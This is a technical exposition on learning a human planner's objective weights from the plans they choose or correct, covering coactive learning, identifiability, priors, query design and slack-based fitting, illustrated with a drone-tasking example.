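A planner may change an assignment because they think the danger is greater or smaller than the software estimates, even if they value a drone the same as before. *Inverse Risk-sensitive Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Shi and Sukhatme, 2024) keeps the rewards fixed and uses the correction to adjust a model of perceived risk. In the paper's example, robots capture moving targets, and larger robots are less likely to suffer damage but use more energy. The solver maximizes the total reward while keeping the probability of every assigned robot staying undamaged at or above δ. After several rounds without damage, a planner may decide that the risk estimates are too pessimistic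 and send smaller robots.

The model uses a formula by the economist Drazen Prelec for the way people distort probabilities. If p is the estimated probability that a robot stays undamaged, then

perceived probability = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

With α and β both equal to 1, the perceived probability is simply p. Taking logarithms turns the constraint into a risk budget:

sum of β(−ln p)^α over all assigned robots ≤ −ln δ.

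The greedy solver repeatedly picks the assignment with the highest reward per unit of this budget, until the next one would exceed the budget. The inverse problem is to find the smallest change to α, β and δ that makes the solver return the planner's assignment. The search again has to consider different orders. It also has to divide the possible values of β and δ into smaller and smaller ranges, because the risk constraint is not convex.

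Shi and Sukhatme illustrate the method with ten robots and four targets, starting from α = 1, β = 1 and δ = 0.8. A bold correction changes these values to 0.49, 0.36 and 0.75. A cautious one changes α to 0.75 and leaves the others as they were. Prelec's formula then gives these perceived probabilities:

| Estimated probability of no damage | Perceived after the bold correction | Perceived after the cautious correction |
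|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 47% |
| 80% | 84% | 72% |
| 90% | 89% | 83% |

At 90 per cent, even the bold planner appears slightly pessimistic. The shape of Prelec's curve produces this pessimism, and the correction may contain no evidence for it.

No number of corrections can determine β and δ separately, because β cancels out when the solver compares two assignments and only the ratio of −ln δ to β matters in the budget constraint. For example, the solver makes exactly the same assignments with β = 1 and δ = 0.81 as with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. The first pair describes a planner who accepts the estimates and tolerates a 19 per cent chance of damage, while the second describes one who thinks the robots are safer than estimated but tolerates only a 10 per cent chance. To choose between such pairs, the method takes the values closer to the starting ones. Because the rewards are fixed, a planner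 who has decided that a target matters more will also look like one who has changed their mind about the danger.

Shi and Sukhatme also tested their method without human suggestions, using random "pseudo-human" assignments for eight robots and eight targets and keeping only those that some parameter values could explain. With a deep enough search, the method came close to the best answer and used less than a megabyte of memory. Trying all combinations of parameter values took five to ten minutes. They leave for future work how to handle corrections that no parameter values can explain.

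### Learning from improvements

The minimal-change rule treats the corrected plan as the one the solver should have returned, but a planner may stop as soon as a plan is good enough. Suppose the planner in the invented mission values a drone at 2.5 points. Plan A then scores 0, B 3.25, C 4 and D 3. The solver, still at L = 1, proposes A, and the planner hurriedly replaces it with D. D is much better than A, but no positive weights make it the best plan, so the minimal-change rule has no solution. The planner's preference for D over A still correctly implies that L is at least 5 ÷ 3.2, or about 1.56.

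Coactive learning uses only this comparison. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced it for systems such as search engines, whose users pick something better than the first suggestion but rarely the best thing available. After each correction, the rule is

new weights = old weights + criteria of the corrected plan − criteria of the proposed plan.

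This is the simple online adjustment from the previous section, except that it uses the full difference instead of a fraction. With a fraction of 0.1, replacing A with D lowers the weight on coverage from 1 to 0.5 and raises the weight on losses from 1 to 1.32. L becomes 2.64, and the solver would propose C, the plan this planner would have scored highest. The result is partly luck, because a fraction of 0.05 would have led to B.

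The guarantee applies to the full adjustment, starting with all weights at zero. Suppose every correction achieves at least a share s of the improvement that was possible. In the example, D gains 3 of the possible 4 points, so s is 0.75. After T missions, the average shortfall of the solver's proposals from the best plans is at most

2R‖w*‖ ÷ (s√T),

where ‖w*‖ is the length of the planner's true weights, treated as a vector, and R is the greatest length of any plan's list of criteria values. Four times as many missions halve the limit. If some corrections achieve less than the share s, or even make the plan worse, the limit rises by their average deficit divided by s. The software does not need to know s.

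The proof uses the length of the learned weight vector and its overlap with the true weights, which is the sum of the products of corresponding weights. The proposed plan scored best under the weights at the time, so a correction never pushes them further in the direction they already point, and after T missions their length is at most 2R√T. Each correction increases the overlap by the true improvement it makes. Since the overlap cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, the total improvement from all corrections is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. The average improvement the planner makes per mission therefore approaches zero as T grows. If each correction achieves a fixed share of the possible improvement, the proposed plans' average shortfall from the best possible plan also approaches zero.

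Shivaswamy and Joachims proved that no method can improve on the √T in general, but their worst case has as many criteria as missions. Their result is therefore consistent with the constant limits in the previous section, which apply to a fixed number of weights.

The researchers also tested whether people's behaviour yields real improvements. Sixteen undergraduates answered ten questions using Google, and the researchers built a corrected ranking by moving every result a student had clicked to the top. Five assessors judged the new ranking better in about 60 per cent of cases and worse in about 10 per cent. In most of the rest, the ranking had not changed. Feedback remained accurate even when students unknowingly received the results in reverse order. The feedback came from real people, but clicking a search result is a much simpler judgement than changing a mission plan. *Learning Preferences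 for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies the same rule to robot arm movements and requires users to improve the movement only on average.

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) reports the tests closest to vehicle tasking. The planner in these tests makes small changes, such as reconnecting two legs of a route, and stops when no change is worth the effort. In one test, four salespersons had to visit 40 points between them. The researchers compared the coactive rule with a minimal-change rule that makes the corrected plan beat the proposed one by a fixed margin. They also tried a version of each rule that reacts more strongly when the planner makes more changes.

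The minimal-change rules did worst overall. The researchers attribute this to noise, which they created in some tests by hiding criteria from the solver. A minimal-change rule changes the weights just enough to satisfy the latest correction, even if that correction is a mistake. The coactive rule may leave a disagreement partly unresolved, so later corrections can outweigh an error. The version that reacts more strongly to heavily edited plans did best in most noisy tests but worst for the four salespersons without noise, possibly because the first few plans needed so many changes that they pushed the weights too far. The routing tests again used simulated planners.

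### What an uncorrected plan means

A planner who leaves a proposed plan unchanged may approve of it, or may have been inattentive, had no time to change it, or assumed that the software knew better. If the planner approves, leaving the plan unchanged is as informative as a demonstration. For example, if the solver proposes plan A at L = 1 and the planner accepts it over plan B, L can be at most 1.2. This limit has no basis if the planner was answering the radio and didn't review the plan.

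When the planner makes no change to a proposed plan, the coactive learning method of Goetschalckx and colleagues leaves the weights as they are, and Shivaswamy and Joachims note that software can easily detect such cases and drop them. The risk of mistaking an unchanged plan for the planner's own choice is greater when someone applies inverse optimization to a file of executed plans. If the planner corrected 5 plans out of 100, the solver produced the other 95, and counting them as the planner's choices makes the existing weights look well supported.

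Even an attentive planner will not correct every flaw, because corrections take effort. If the planner would change plan A only for a gain of more than one point, silence means B is at most one point better than A, which limits L to 1.6 instead of 1.2. *MILE* (2025) builds this idea into a model of when people take over from a robot. The probability of a takeover depends on what the person expects the robot to do, how bad the outcome might be and how much effort it takes to intervene. When intervening takes no effort, people may do it continually, and silence is strong evidence of approval, but silence is compatible with many different preferences when intervening takes a lot of effort.

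Whether people correct a machine also seems to depend on how well it has performed. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the correct hole. For some participants the robot headed for the correct hole in 75 per cent of attempts, and for others in only 25 per cent. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the less accurate robot and were more prone to give the more accurate one corrections it did not need. The researchers had expected people to trust the more accurate robot too much and miss its errors.

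Fatigue may partly explain this, since the poorly performing robot needed help three times out of four. Deference to a capable machine does not fit the result, though it could still matter for mission plans, where the right answer is much harder to see than a matching colour. If planners behave the same way, a tasking system would receive too few corrections when it needs them most, while its weights are still poor.

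The timing of corrections can also mislead. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot over 24 training runs. These people stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress, not after each poor action, so their silence before then did not mean they approved of its actions. Their corrections were also worse than their demonstrations, which is a problem for any rule that treats the corrected version as ideal.

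In the same study, Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by their success with real people, then ranked them again with simulated people. The two rankings were identical when the simulated people reacted to a lack of progress, but less similar when they reacted to each poor action, a common assumption in earlier work. Tests with simulated planners may therefore not identify the method that works best with human ones.

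A plan can also become wrong after the planner has accepted it. In *When does a Human Replan?*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2018) consider a robot crossing a map with moving enemies. The user chooses a balance between speed, stealth and efficiency, and the robot follows a path that matches it. If an enemy approaches, the path is no longer stealthy, even though neither the path nor the user's preference has changed.

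Software that learns from the resulting correction has to use the circumstances at the time the planner made it. Suppose the planner in the invented mission values each drone at 1 point (L = 1) and accepts plan A, and new threats then raise plan A's expected losses from 4 to 6. A now scores 4, so the planner switches to B, which still scores 5.5. If the software used the old losses, it would wrongly infer from the switch that L is at least 1.2. With the new losses, it infers only that L is at least 0.67.

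Shaikh and Goodrich propose four occasions for reconsidering a path: at regular intervals, when the path has drifted too far from the chosen balance, when a new path would pass obstacles on a different side, and whenever the user pauses the robot. In the first three cases, the screen shows the current and new paths, and the user chooses to stay or switch. A decision to stay is better evidence of the user's preferences than silence because the user has seen a specific alternative and turned it down. But frequent prompts can annoy users, and an annoyed user may click "stay" without looking. Shaikh and Goodrich planned to limit how often the prompts appear but had not yet tested them in a user study.

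## When many sets of weights fit the same plans

A weight is identifiable if no other value would fit the planner's choices equally well. Weights inferred from plans are often not identifiable, even when the planner is perfectly consistent. After the first invented mission, in which the planner chose plan B, a drone could be worth anything from 1.2 to 2 coverage points. More plans may narrow such a range, but some ambiguities remain no matter how many plans of the same kind the planner makes.

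### What the plans leave open

The overall size of the weights can never be identified, because multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the best plan unchanged. The compatible weights of a linear problem therefore form a cone, a set that contains every positive multiple of its members, as *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (Gupta and Zhang, 2020) shows. Normalization picks one multiple, which is harmless for ranking plans but can mislead people who compare planners. Plans reveal only the ratio between weights, so if coverage has a weight of 1 for everyone, and losses get 1.5 for one planner and 3 for another, the second planner may value drones twice as much as the first or coverage half as much.

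Even with a fixed scale, a finite number of choices usually leaves a range of possible weights, as in the first mission. The same happens in linear problems, where the best plan typically lies at a corner of the region of possible plans. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) points out that a corner is optimal for a cone of objectives. In the flight-hours example, any weights with w_N ≥ w_S ≥ 0 explain why the planner filled the north first.

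A plan can give the exact ratio of the weights only if the slightest change in them would change the plan. Suppose the north has no six-hour limit, the value of each area grows with the square root of the hours flown there, and the planner assigns 8 hours to the north and 2 to the south. The last minute flown in each area must then be worth the same, or the planner would have moved it. So w_N ÷ √8 = w_S ÷ √2, and the northern weight is exactly twice the southern one. This ratio depends on the assumed square root. If value grew with the logarithm of the hours, the same plan would imply a ratio of four.

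Recording errors can also produce false precision, so a narrow range of weights doesn't always mean the data are good. In the original flight-hours example, suppose the log has 5.9 hours in the north and 4.1 in the south instead of 6 and 4. The northern limit then appears not to have been reached, so its shadow price must be zero and only equal weights are compatible. This six-minute error reduces a wide range of weights to a single ratio. Gupta and Zhang describe this problem in earlier methods and avoid it by looking for the corner that best fits several noisy observations of the same decision.

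Some criteria always move together. Suppose the planner also cares about delay, and each drone lost holds up the mission by ten minutes. If D is the weight of a minute's delay, the score is

coverage − L × losses − D × 10 × losses = coverage − (L + 10D) × losses.

Choosing B now implies only that L + 10D is between 1.2 and 2. A planner with L = 1.5 and D = 0 would make the same plans as one with L = 0.5 and D = 0.1. Further missions can narrow the range for this sum, but they can't show how much of it comes from each weight. That matters when delays and drone losses are no longer linked. If fog would delay a plan by 30 minutes without endangering any drones, the first planner would deduct nothing for the delay and the second would deduct 3 points.

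If the plans available within each mission all score the same on a criterion, that criterion cancels out of every inequality. For example, if all the plans in a mission burn the same amount of fuel, the planner's choice is compatible with any weight on fuel, even if fuel use varies between missions. The software will still report a weight for fuel, but under the rule of staying close to the starting estimate, it will be the designers' original figure, listed alongside weights that were inferred from the planner's choices.

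### A rule or a high price

Suppose a planner never sends drones over a village. The planner may be obeying a ban on overflights, or may put a large weight on not disturbing the people who live there. If the longest recorded detour, measured by lost coverage, gave up 3 points to avoid an overflight, then any weight of 3 or more per overflight fits the plans, and so does a ban.

The difference appears when a detour loses many points. If flying over the village would gain 20 points, a solver with a weight of 5 would do it, but a solver with a constraint would not. The minimal-change rule is especially risky here because, starting from zero, it would set the weight at 3, and the solver would then fly over the village for a gain of 3.5 points. A single recorded flight over the village would show that the ban was not absolute and would put an upper limit on the weight, but a planner who is obeying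 a rule will never make that flight.

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) treats rules as soft constraints, each with a finite penalty for breaking it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues for hard constraints in safety-critical systems, such as a rule that an autonomous car must not hit pedestrians. Its method assumes the demonstrator's other goals are known and looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. If L is already known to be 1.5 and the planner keeps rejecting better-scoring plans that cross the village, a ban on crossing it would explain those choices.

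This method needs the weights to find the constraints, while the methods in the previous sections need the constraints to find the weights. According to Chan and colleagues, work on linear problems generally estimates one and assumes the other. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the growing literature on inferring constraints from step-by-step behaviour. If the constraints can take any form, accepted plans provide very little information, because suitable constraints can make any plan optimal.

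Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022) make this point in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions* and propose using rejected plans as well. In radiotherapy, a specialist drafts a treatment plan and an oncologist accepts it or sends it back. Most accepted plans did not meet all the clinical guidelines, and oncologists sometimes reject plans that do. The method looks for constraints that allow the accepted plans and exclude the rejected ones. A tasking system could treat the proposals that planners replace as rejected plans, but a planner who replaces plan A with plan B may consider A permissible and merely worse. The radiotherapy application has a similar problem, since an oncologist may reject an allowable plan because they believe a better one is possible.

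Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, infer rules about what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order. For example, an aircraft must always avoid no-fly zones. Their method gives each possible set of rules a probability. Each additional rule that an acceptable demonstration satisfies doubles the likelihood of that demonstration, so after ten missions that comply with the no-fly rule, the data favour including it by 1,024 to 1, before accounting for the prior.

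This factor is the same whether or not breaking the rule would have brought any benefit. Ten missions that never came near the village would count as heavily as ten that took long detours to avoid it. Still, the inferred rules were more than 90 per cent similar to the true ones in a simulated task and in setting a dinner table. Shah and colleagues also applied the method to exercises with many friendly and hostile combat aircraft, where its assessments of the missions agreed well with those of an expert acting as commander.

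### When the ambiguity matters

Suppose the planner's file contains only the first mission, and mission 2 offers two plans. Plan E has 8 points of coverage and 2 expected losses, and plan F has 5 points and no losses. The table compares two values of L compatible with the planner's choice of B.

| Plan | Score at L = 1.3 | Score at L = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission 1: A | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Mission 1: B | 5.05 | 4.3 |
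| Mission 1: C | 4 | 4 |
| Mission 1: D | 3.96 | 3.56 |
| Mission 2: E | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Mission 2: F | 5 | 5 |

The ambiguity is harmless in mission 1, because plan B is best at both L = 1.3 and L = 1.8. In mission 2, the choice depends on L, with plan E best at 1.3 and plan F best at 1.8. The choice in mission 1 would also depend on L if a breakdown ruled out plan B, since the second-best plan is A at L = 1.3 and C at L = 1.8.

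Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general test. Let f be the function that takes an objective and returns the behaviour it would produce, and let g be the function that takes an objective and returns whatever the user needs, such as the best plan for the next mission. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if, for any two objectives R₁ and R₂,

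f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Their theory covers step-by-step behaviour, where the objective is a reward function that assigns a value to each action and its outcome. They apply the test to the three standard models of a demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrator always acts optimally in the first model, makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often in the second, and gives up some reward to behave less predictably in the third. If the learned reward function is used in the environment where the demonstrator acted, all three models pass the test for finding optimal behaviour, provided that an optimal demonstrator reveals every action that ties for best. Behaviour under the two models with some randomness also reveals how the demonstrator would rank the inferior options, which optimal behaviour generally does not, just as the choice of B did not show whether A or C came second.

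These guarantees no longer hold when the environment changes. Suppose each flight has a 10 per cent chance of losing the drone. Adding a reward of 1 for every safe return and a penalty of 9 for every loss changes nothing on average, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so we cannot tell from the demonstrator's behaviour whether these terms belong in the objective. If the chance of loss rises to 11 per cent, the two terms subtract an average of 0.1 per flight. A reward of 1,000 and a penalty of 9,000 would also average zero at 10 per cent, but at 11 per cent they subtract 100 per flight, and the solver might ground the fleet.

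Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. Under any of the three standard models, some pairs of reward functions produce identical behaviour in the original environment but have different optimal behaviour in the new one. Such pairs exist whenever the probabilities of what follows an action differ between the two environments, even for a single action in a single situation. Whatever behaviour the demonstrator shows, some pairs of compatible reward functions are also arbitrarily close to the maximum distance apart in the new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 means that they rank all ways of behaving identically. A similar result holds if the learned reward function is used with a different discount rate, the rate at which later rewards count for less.

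The theorem is a worst-case result about all possible reward functions, and a tasking objective with a handful of criteria is much more restricted. If the only criteria are coverage and losses, the objective has no separate term for safe returns that could compensate for a different weight on losses. But if the designers include both returns and losses, and the chance of loss has always been 10 per cent, there will always be nine expected returns for each expected loss. Different pairs of weights then fit the past plans equally well, as with delay and losses, but can favour different plans when the threat changes.

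A yes-or-no test also does not measure how much worse a wrong choice would be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the largest loss that the remaining ambiguity could cause in a given use, and choose the option that minimizes it. In mission 2, the largest loss from choosing E is 1 point, which occurs if L is 2, when E scores 4 and F scores 5. The largest loss from choosing F is 0.6 points, which occurs if L is 1.2, when E scores 5.6 and F scores 5. The cautious choice is therefore F, and if 0.6 points is too much to risk, the software needs more evidence. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward function and treat it as the true one.

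With many criteria, the extremes may be hard to find exactly. *Deciding When to Decide* suggests running the inference several times with different starting points or tolerances and reporting how much the answer for the new setting varies. This is easy to do, but even if the runs agree, other compatible sets of weights might give a different answer.

### Missions that narrow the range

If the planner chooses E in mission 2, L must be at most 1.5, so its range narrows to 1.2 to 1.5. If the planner chooses F, the range narrows to 1.5 to 2. Repeating the first mission would not narrow the range. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) deals with repeated, noisy observations of one unchanged problem. Such observations can establish the best decision while leaving many objectives possible.

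More missions help identify the weights only if they vary in the right ways. Separating the weight on delay from the weight on losses requires a mission with delays that don't come from losing drones. Finding the weight on fuel requires available plans that burn different amounts of it. A thousand missions that vary only in coverage and losses would not be enough for either.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for choosing the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. The method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the one expected to give the most information about combinations of weights that are still poorly estimated. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and prove that the shortfall in a new environment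 has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from combinations of weights that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments cannot reduce it.

Villin and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated mazes with goals of different values. A version without the initial cycle needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple rotation did with 100. This version often picked mazes in which no goal could be reached. The simulated expert moved at random in these mazes, which showed that the places it could reach were equally valuable. In another test, with ten randomly generated environments that differed to varying degrees, the same version also did best in environments it had not seen. Choosing among the ten environments made no difference when they all revealed the same information.

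These experts were computer programs that followed the assumed model exactly, so the savings with human planners may be smaller. The method also suits exercises better than operations, because a training staff can design a mission in which saving time means giving up a drone, while a planner in the field can't choose the missions.

### Choosing weights within the range

The solver needs one set of weights even when the range that fits the plans is wide. Prior knowledge can guide the choice: the classical rule stays close to the designers' estimate, and Gupta and Zhang stay close to a reference set of weights. A Bayesian method instead starts with a prior, which gives every possible set of weights a probability, and updates these probabilities after each plan. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) takes this approach, which yields a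 distribution over the weights rather than a single estimate.

A prior can make some weights more probable than others when the data fit them equally well, but the data still don't show which are right. If the planner always chooses the best plan, the update rules out weights that don't fit those choices and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Even after a thousand missions, the prior alone determines how the combined weight on delay and losses is divided between the two.

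There is also no neutral prior, because two priors that both look impartial can give different predictions for the same planner after the same choice. If all values of L from 1.2 to 2 are equally likely, the chance that the planner will choose E in mission 2 is 37.5 per cent. If the weights add up to 1 and all compatible values of the weight on losses are equally likely, the chance is 45 per cent.

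Another option is to choose a point near the middle of the range. The incenter, which Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) introduced in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, is the set of weights farthest by angle from the edges of the compatible cone. In mission 1, the edges are the directions in which the weight on losses is 1.2 and 2 times the weight on coverage, at about 50.2 and 63.4 degrees from the coverage axis. The incenter is halfway between them, at 56.8 degrees, which gives an L of about 1.53, as the margin rule of Fatemi and colleagues did.

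With three or more criteria, the cone may have many sides, and its centre can be defined in different ways. The incenter is the axis of the widest circular cone that fits inside it. The circumcenter is the axis of the narrowest circular cone that contains it. Choosing the circumcenter limits the error if the true weights lie as far from the chosen ones as the cone allows. The incenter is less sensitive to small errors in the data, which would move the cone's edges. It is also much easier to compute, because a margin rule makes finding it a convex problem. Finding the circumcenter is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

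Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared these choices using simulated experts with six weights and up to 100 observed decisions. The incenter recovered the weights better, and led to better decisions, than the circumcenter, an arbitrary compatible point or the weights from the classical cutting-plane algorithm. Computing the incenter took 98 seconds, and computing the circumcenter took 1,323. Two versions with elliptical cones, which are more flexible, did about as well as the incenter but took at least nine times as long. The researchers suggest that these three methods did best because they choose weights well inside the compatible cone.

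However, the middle of the range depends on the units. If the system counted losses in tenths of a drone, the same calculation would put the incenter at about 1.60 points per drone instead of 1.53, even though the planner's choice and the range would be the same. Both values lead to plan F in mission 2, but in a mission with a threshold between them, the choice of units would change the plan.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) instead uses the average of the compatible reward functions, for which it derives simple formulas. In mission 1, the average of all compatible values of L is 1.6. A central choice is usually less extreme than a point on the edge, but it is still a guess, and the planner may actually value a drone at 1.2 points.

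### Questions for the planner

Software can narrow the range faster by asking the planner to choose between two plans. The most useful question divides the range in half. If L is between 1.2 and 2, the software could offer one plan with 8 points and 2 expected losses and another with 4.8 points and no expected losses. The two plans tie at L = 1.6, so either answer eliminates half the range. Four such questions would reduce the width of the range from 0.8 to 0.05.

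With more criteria, the software has to choose which uncertainty to reduce first. Gupta and Zhang choose each new problem to shrink the set of compatible weights as much as possible. In simulations of customer choice and production planning, this substantially reduced the number of observations they needed.

The most informative questions are also the hardest to answer. If the planner's true L is 1.58, the two plans above differ by only 0.04 points, and a tired planner could easily pick the wrong one. Strict halving would then permanently discard the true value. A Bayesian method that allows for mistakes can recover from a wrong answer but needs more questions. The planner may also choose differently in a hypothetical question than with real drones at stake.

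If the planner refuses to fly over the village for a gain of 20 points, the weight on overflights is at least 20, but no refusal can prove that it is infinite. It is better to ask directly whether the village is off limits. The planner can answer that without giving a number, though the answer may describe the official rule better than what the planner would do in an emergency.

### How much evidence is enough

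The software can stop asking when the remaining uncertainty no longer threatens the quality of its plans. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test for robots that learn from demonstrations:

1. Use the demonstrations to draw a large sample of probable weights.
2. For each set of weights in the sample, compute how far the robot's current behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour.
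3. Find a level that the shortfall exceeds in only a small share of cases, such as 5 per cent, and allow for the limited size of the sample.
4. Stop if this level is below a threshold that the user has chosen. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

Trinh and colleagues express the shortfall as a percentage of the gap in reward between the best behaviour and random behaviour, so a user can set a threshold without knowing the reward's units.

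Suppose that after the first mission all values of L from 1.2 to 2 are equally probable, and the solver is about to choose F in mission 2. F falls short of E only if L is below 1.5. There is a 95 per cent chance that L is at least 1.24, in which case choosing F loses no more than 0.52 points.

In a simulated grid of 25 squares with four features, the bounds came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and were almost always correct. Trinh and colleagues also tested the method with human users, and the robots reached the performance the users wanted without perfect demonstrations. They compared the method with a simpler rule, which stops collecting demonstrations once the robot's behaviour has stayed the same over several of them. If a planner kept repeating mission 1, that rule would soon end the collection, although the solver might still choose the wrong plan in mission 2.

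The Bayesian test can fail in the same way if it measures the shortfall only in familiar missions. In mission 1, for example, the shortfall is zero after a single choice. Designers need to run the test on the missions they expect to face, including those in which a usual link between criteria no longer holds. The result also depends on the prior and on the assumed model of how the planner decides. Trinh and colleagues assume that planners are more likely to choose better actions, with a set degree of reliability. If the actual planner is less reliable than that, the software may stop asking too soon.

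## When no set of weights fits all the plans

Suppose the planner chose plan B in mission 1 and plan E in mission 2. These choices put L, the worth of a drone in coverage points, between 1.2 and 1.5. Mission 3 offers plan G, with 6 points of coverage and 1 expected loss, and plan H, with 3 points and no losses. The planner chooses H, giving up 3 points to save one drone. That makes sense only if L is at least 3, so no value of L fits all three choices, and the exact-fit methods find no solution.

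Such conflicts are normal. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) argue in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* that any realistic data will contain recording errors, hasty decisions or choices based on an objective the analyst has not considered.

### Where contradictions come from

The simplest explanation for H is a slip. A planner with two minutes left before launch may misread a figure or settle for a plan that is good enough. Unlike a systematic bias, slips go in different directions, so a suitable method can average them out over a large file of past plans.

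The file may also mix the work of several people. If one planner chose B and E and another chose H, each may be perfectly consistent. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of airline pilots who flew the same prescribed flight plan so differently that learning from one flight was more practical than learning from all of them.

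Priorities change as well. If the team lost half its drones between missions 2 and 3, the planner would have good reason to guard the rest more closely.

Or the planner may have known something that is not in the file. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose one treatment for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another for everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, a standard method infers that the second treatment is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. In mission 3, the planner may have heard about a new missile battery on G's route. If G's expected losses were 2.5 instead of 1, H would be the better plan for any L of at least 1.2, and the contradiction would disappear.

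The three choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. Names and dates on the plans would help, and so would a record of what the planner had on screen. Repeating mission 3 would also help, because a planner who takes G the second time probably slipped the first time.

### A reasonable plan that no weights select

A careful planner with fixed priorities and no private information can still make choices that contradict the model if the objective has the wrong form. In mission 1, plan D beats C only if L is at most 1.25, and beats B only if L is at least 2.86. No value of L meets both conditions, so the solver never chooses D, even though no other plan is better on both criteria.

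This happens because a weighted sum scores a mixture of plans as the average of the plans in it. Flying B in 8 missions out of 15 and C in the other 7 would lose 0.8 drones per mission, the same as D, but would cover 5.6 points on average instead of 5. Whatever L is, at least one of B and C therefore scores at least 0.6 points more than D. Optimization researchers call a plan like D unsupported. A planner with only one mission can't fly a mixture, so the comparison means little to them.

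A planner could sensibly choose D because it has the widest coverage of any plan with at most one expected loss. The planner may also feel that each additional loss is worse than the last. If the score is coverage minus k times the square of expected losses, D is the best plan for any k between about 1.24 and 1.56. At k = 1.4, D scores 4.10, C scores 4 and B scores 3.85.

The square of losses is one more criterion with a weight, so the methods for weighted sums still work. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show how to write any quadratic objective this way, with a weight for each product of two quantities. This adds more weights to learn, which requires more plans to learn them from. For example, ten criteria have 55 squares and products.

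More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem's cause. If a planner chose D a thousand times, the gap would still be at least 0.6 points each time. Software that lets the weights take either sign would report a perfect fit, because D is the best plan for someone who dislikes coverage and counts each lost drone as a gain. Designers should therefore fix the signs of the weights in advance.

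### Adding slack to the exact fit

The usual way to handle imperfect data is to let each observed plan fall short of the best one and to keep the shortfalls small. If x̂ₘ is the observed plan in mission m, the inequality from the exact-fit algorithm becomes

w₁f₁(x̂ₘ) + … + wₙfₙ(x̂ₘ) + εₘ ≥ w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x), for every allowed plan x.

The slack εₘ is zero or more, and the program finds the weights that minimize the total slack. If the total is zero, the weights are compatible with every plan. Chan and colleagues show that, for linear problems, this program is still linear and includes Ahuja and Orlin's exact fit as a special case.

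The cutting-plane algorithm needs only two changes. Step 1 now proposes the weights with the least total slack, using the starting estimate to break ties. Step 3 accepts them if the solver's best plan beats each observed plan by no more than the observed plan's slack.

With the three missions and a starting estimate of L = 3, the solver scores C above B and F above E, so the algorithm adds an inequality for each. The value closest to 3 that satisfies both without slack is L = 1.5. At that value, G scores 1.5 points higher than H, so the algorithm adds a third inequality. No L satisfies all three, but the total slack is still smallest at L = 1.5, so the algorithm stops there.

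| L | Shortfall of B | Shortfall of E | Shortfall of H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |

At L = 1.5, the solver would still choose G over H, so H remains unexplained. Raising L by 0.1 would bring H 0.1 points closer to G but put E 0.2 points behind F, because E and F differ by two drones and G and H by only one. A choice between plans that differ by more drones therefore has more influence on the estimate of L, whether or not the planner thought about it more carefully.

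Minimizing the largest shortfall instead of the total gives L = 2, where E and H each fall one point short. With L = 2, the solver may reproduce none of the planner's three choices. It would pick F and G instead of E and H, and in mission 1 it might return C, which ties with B. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also propose a version for planners who accept any plan within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of one point, all three choices are consistent with L = 2, but the solver's plans would be no closer to the planner's.

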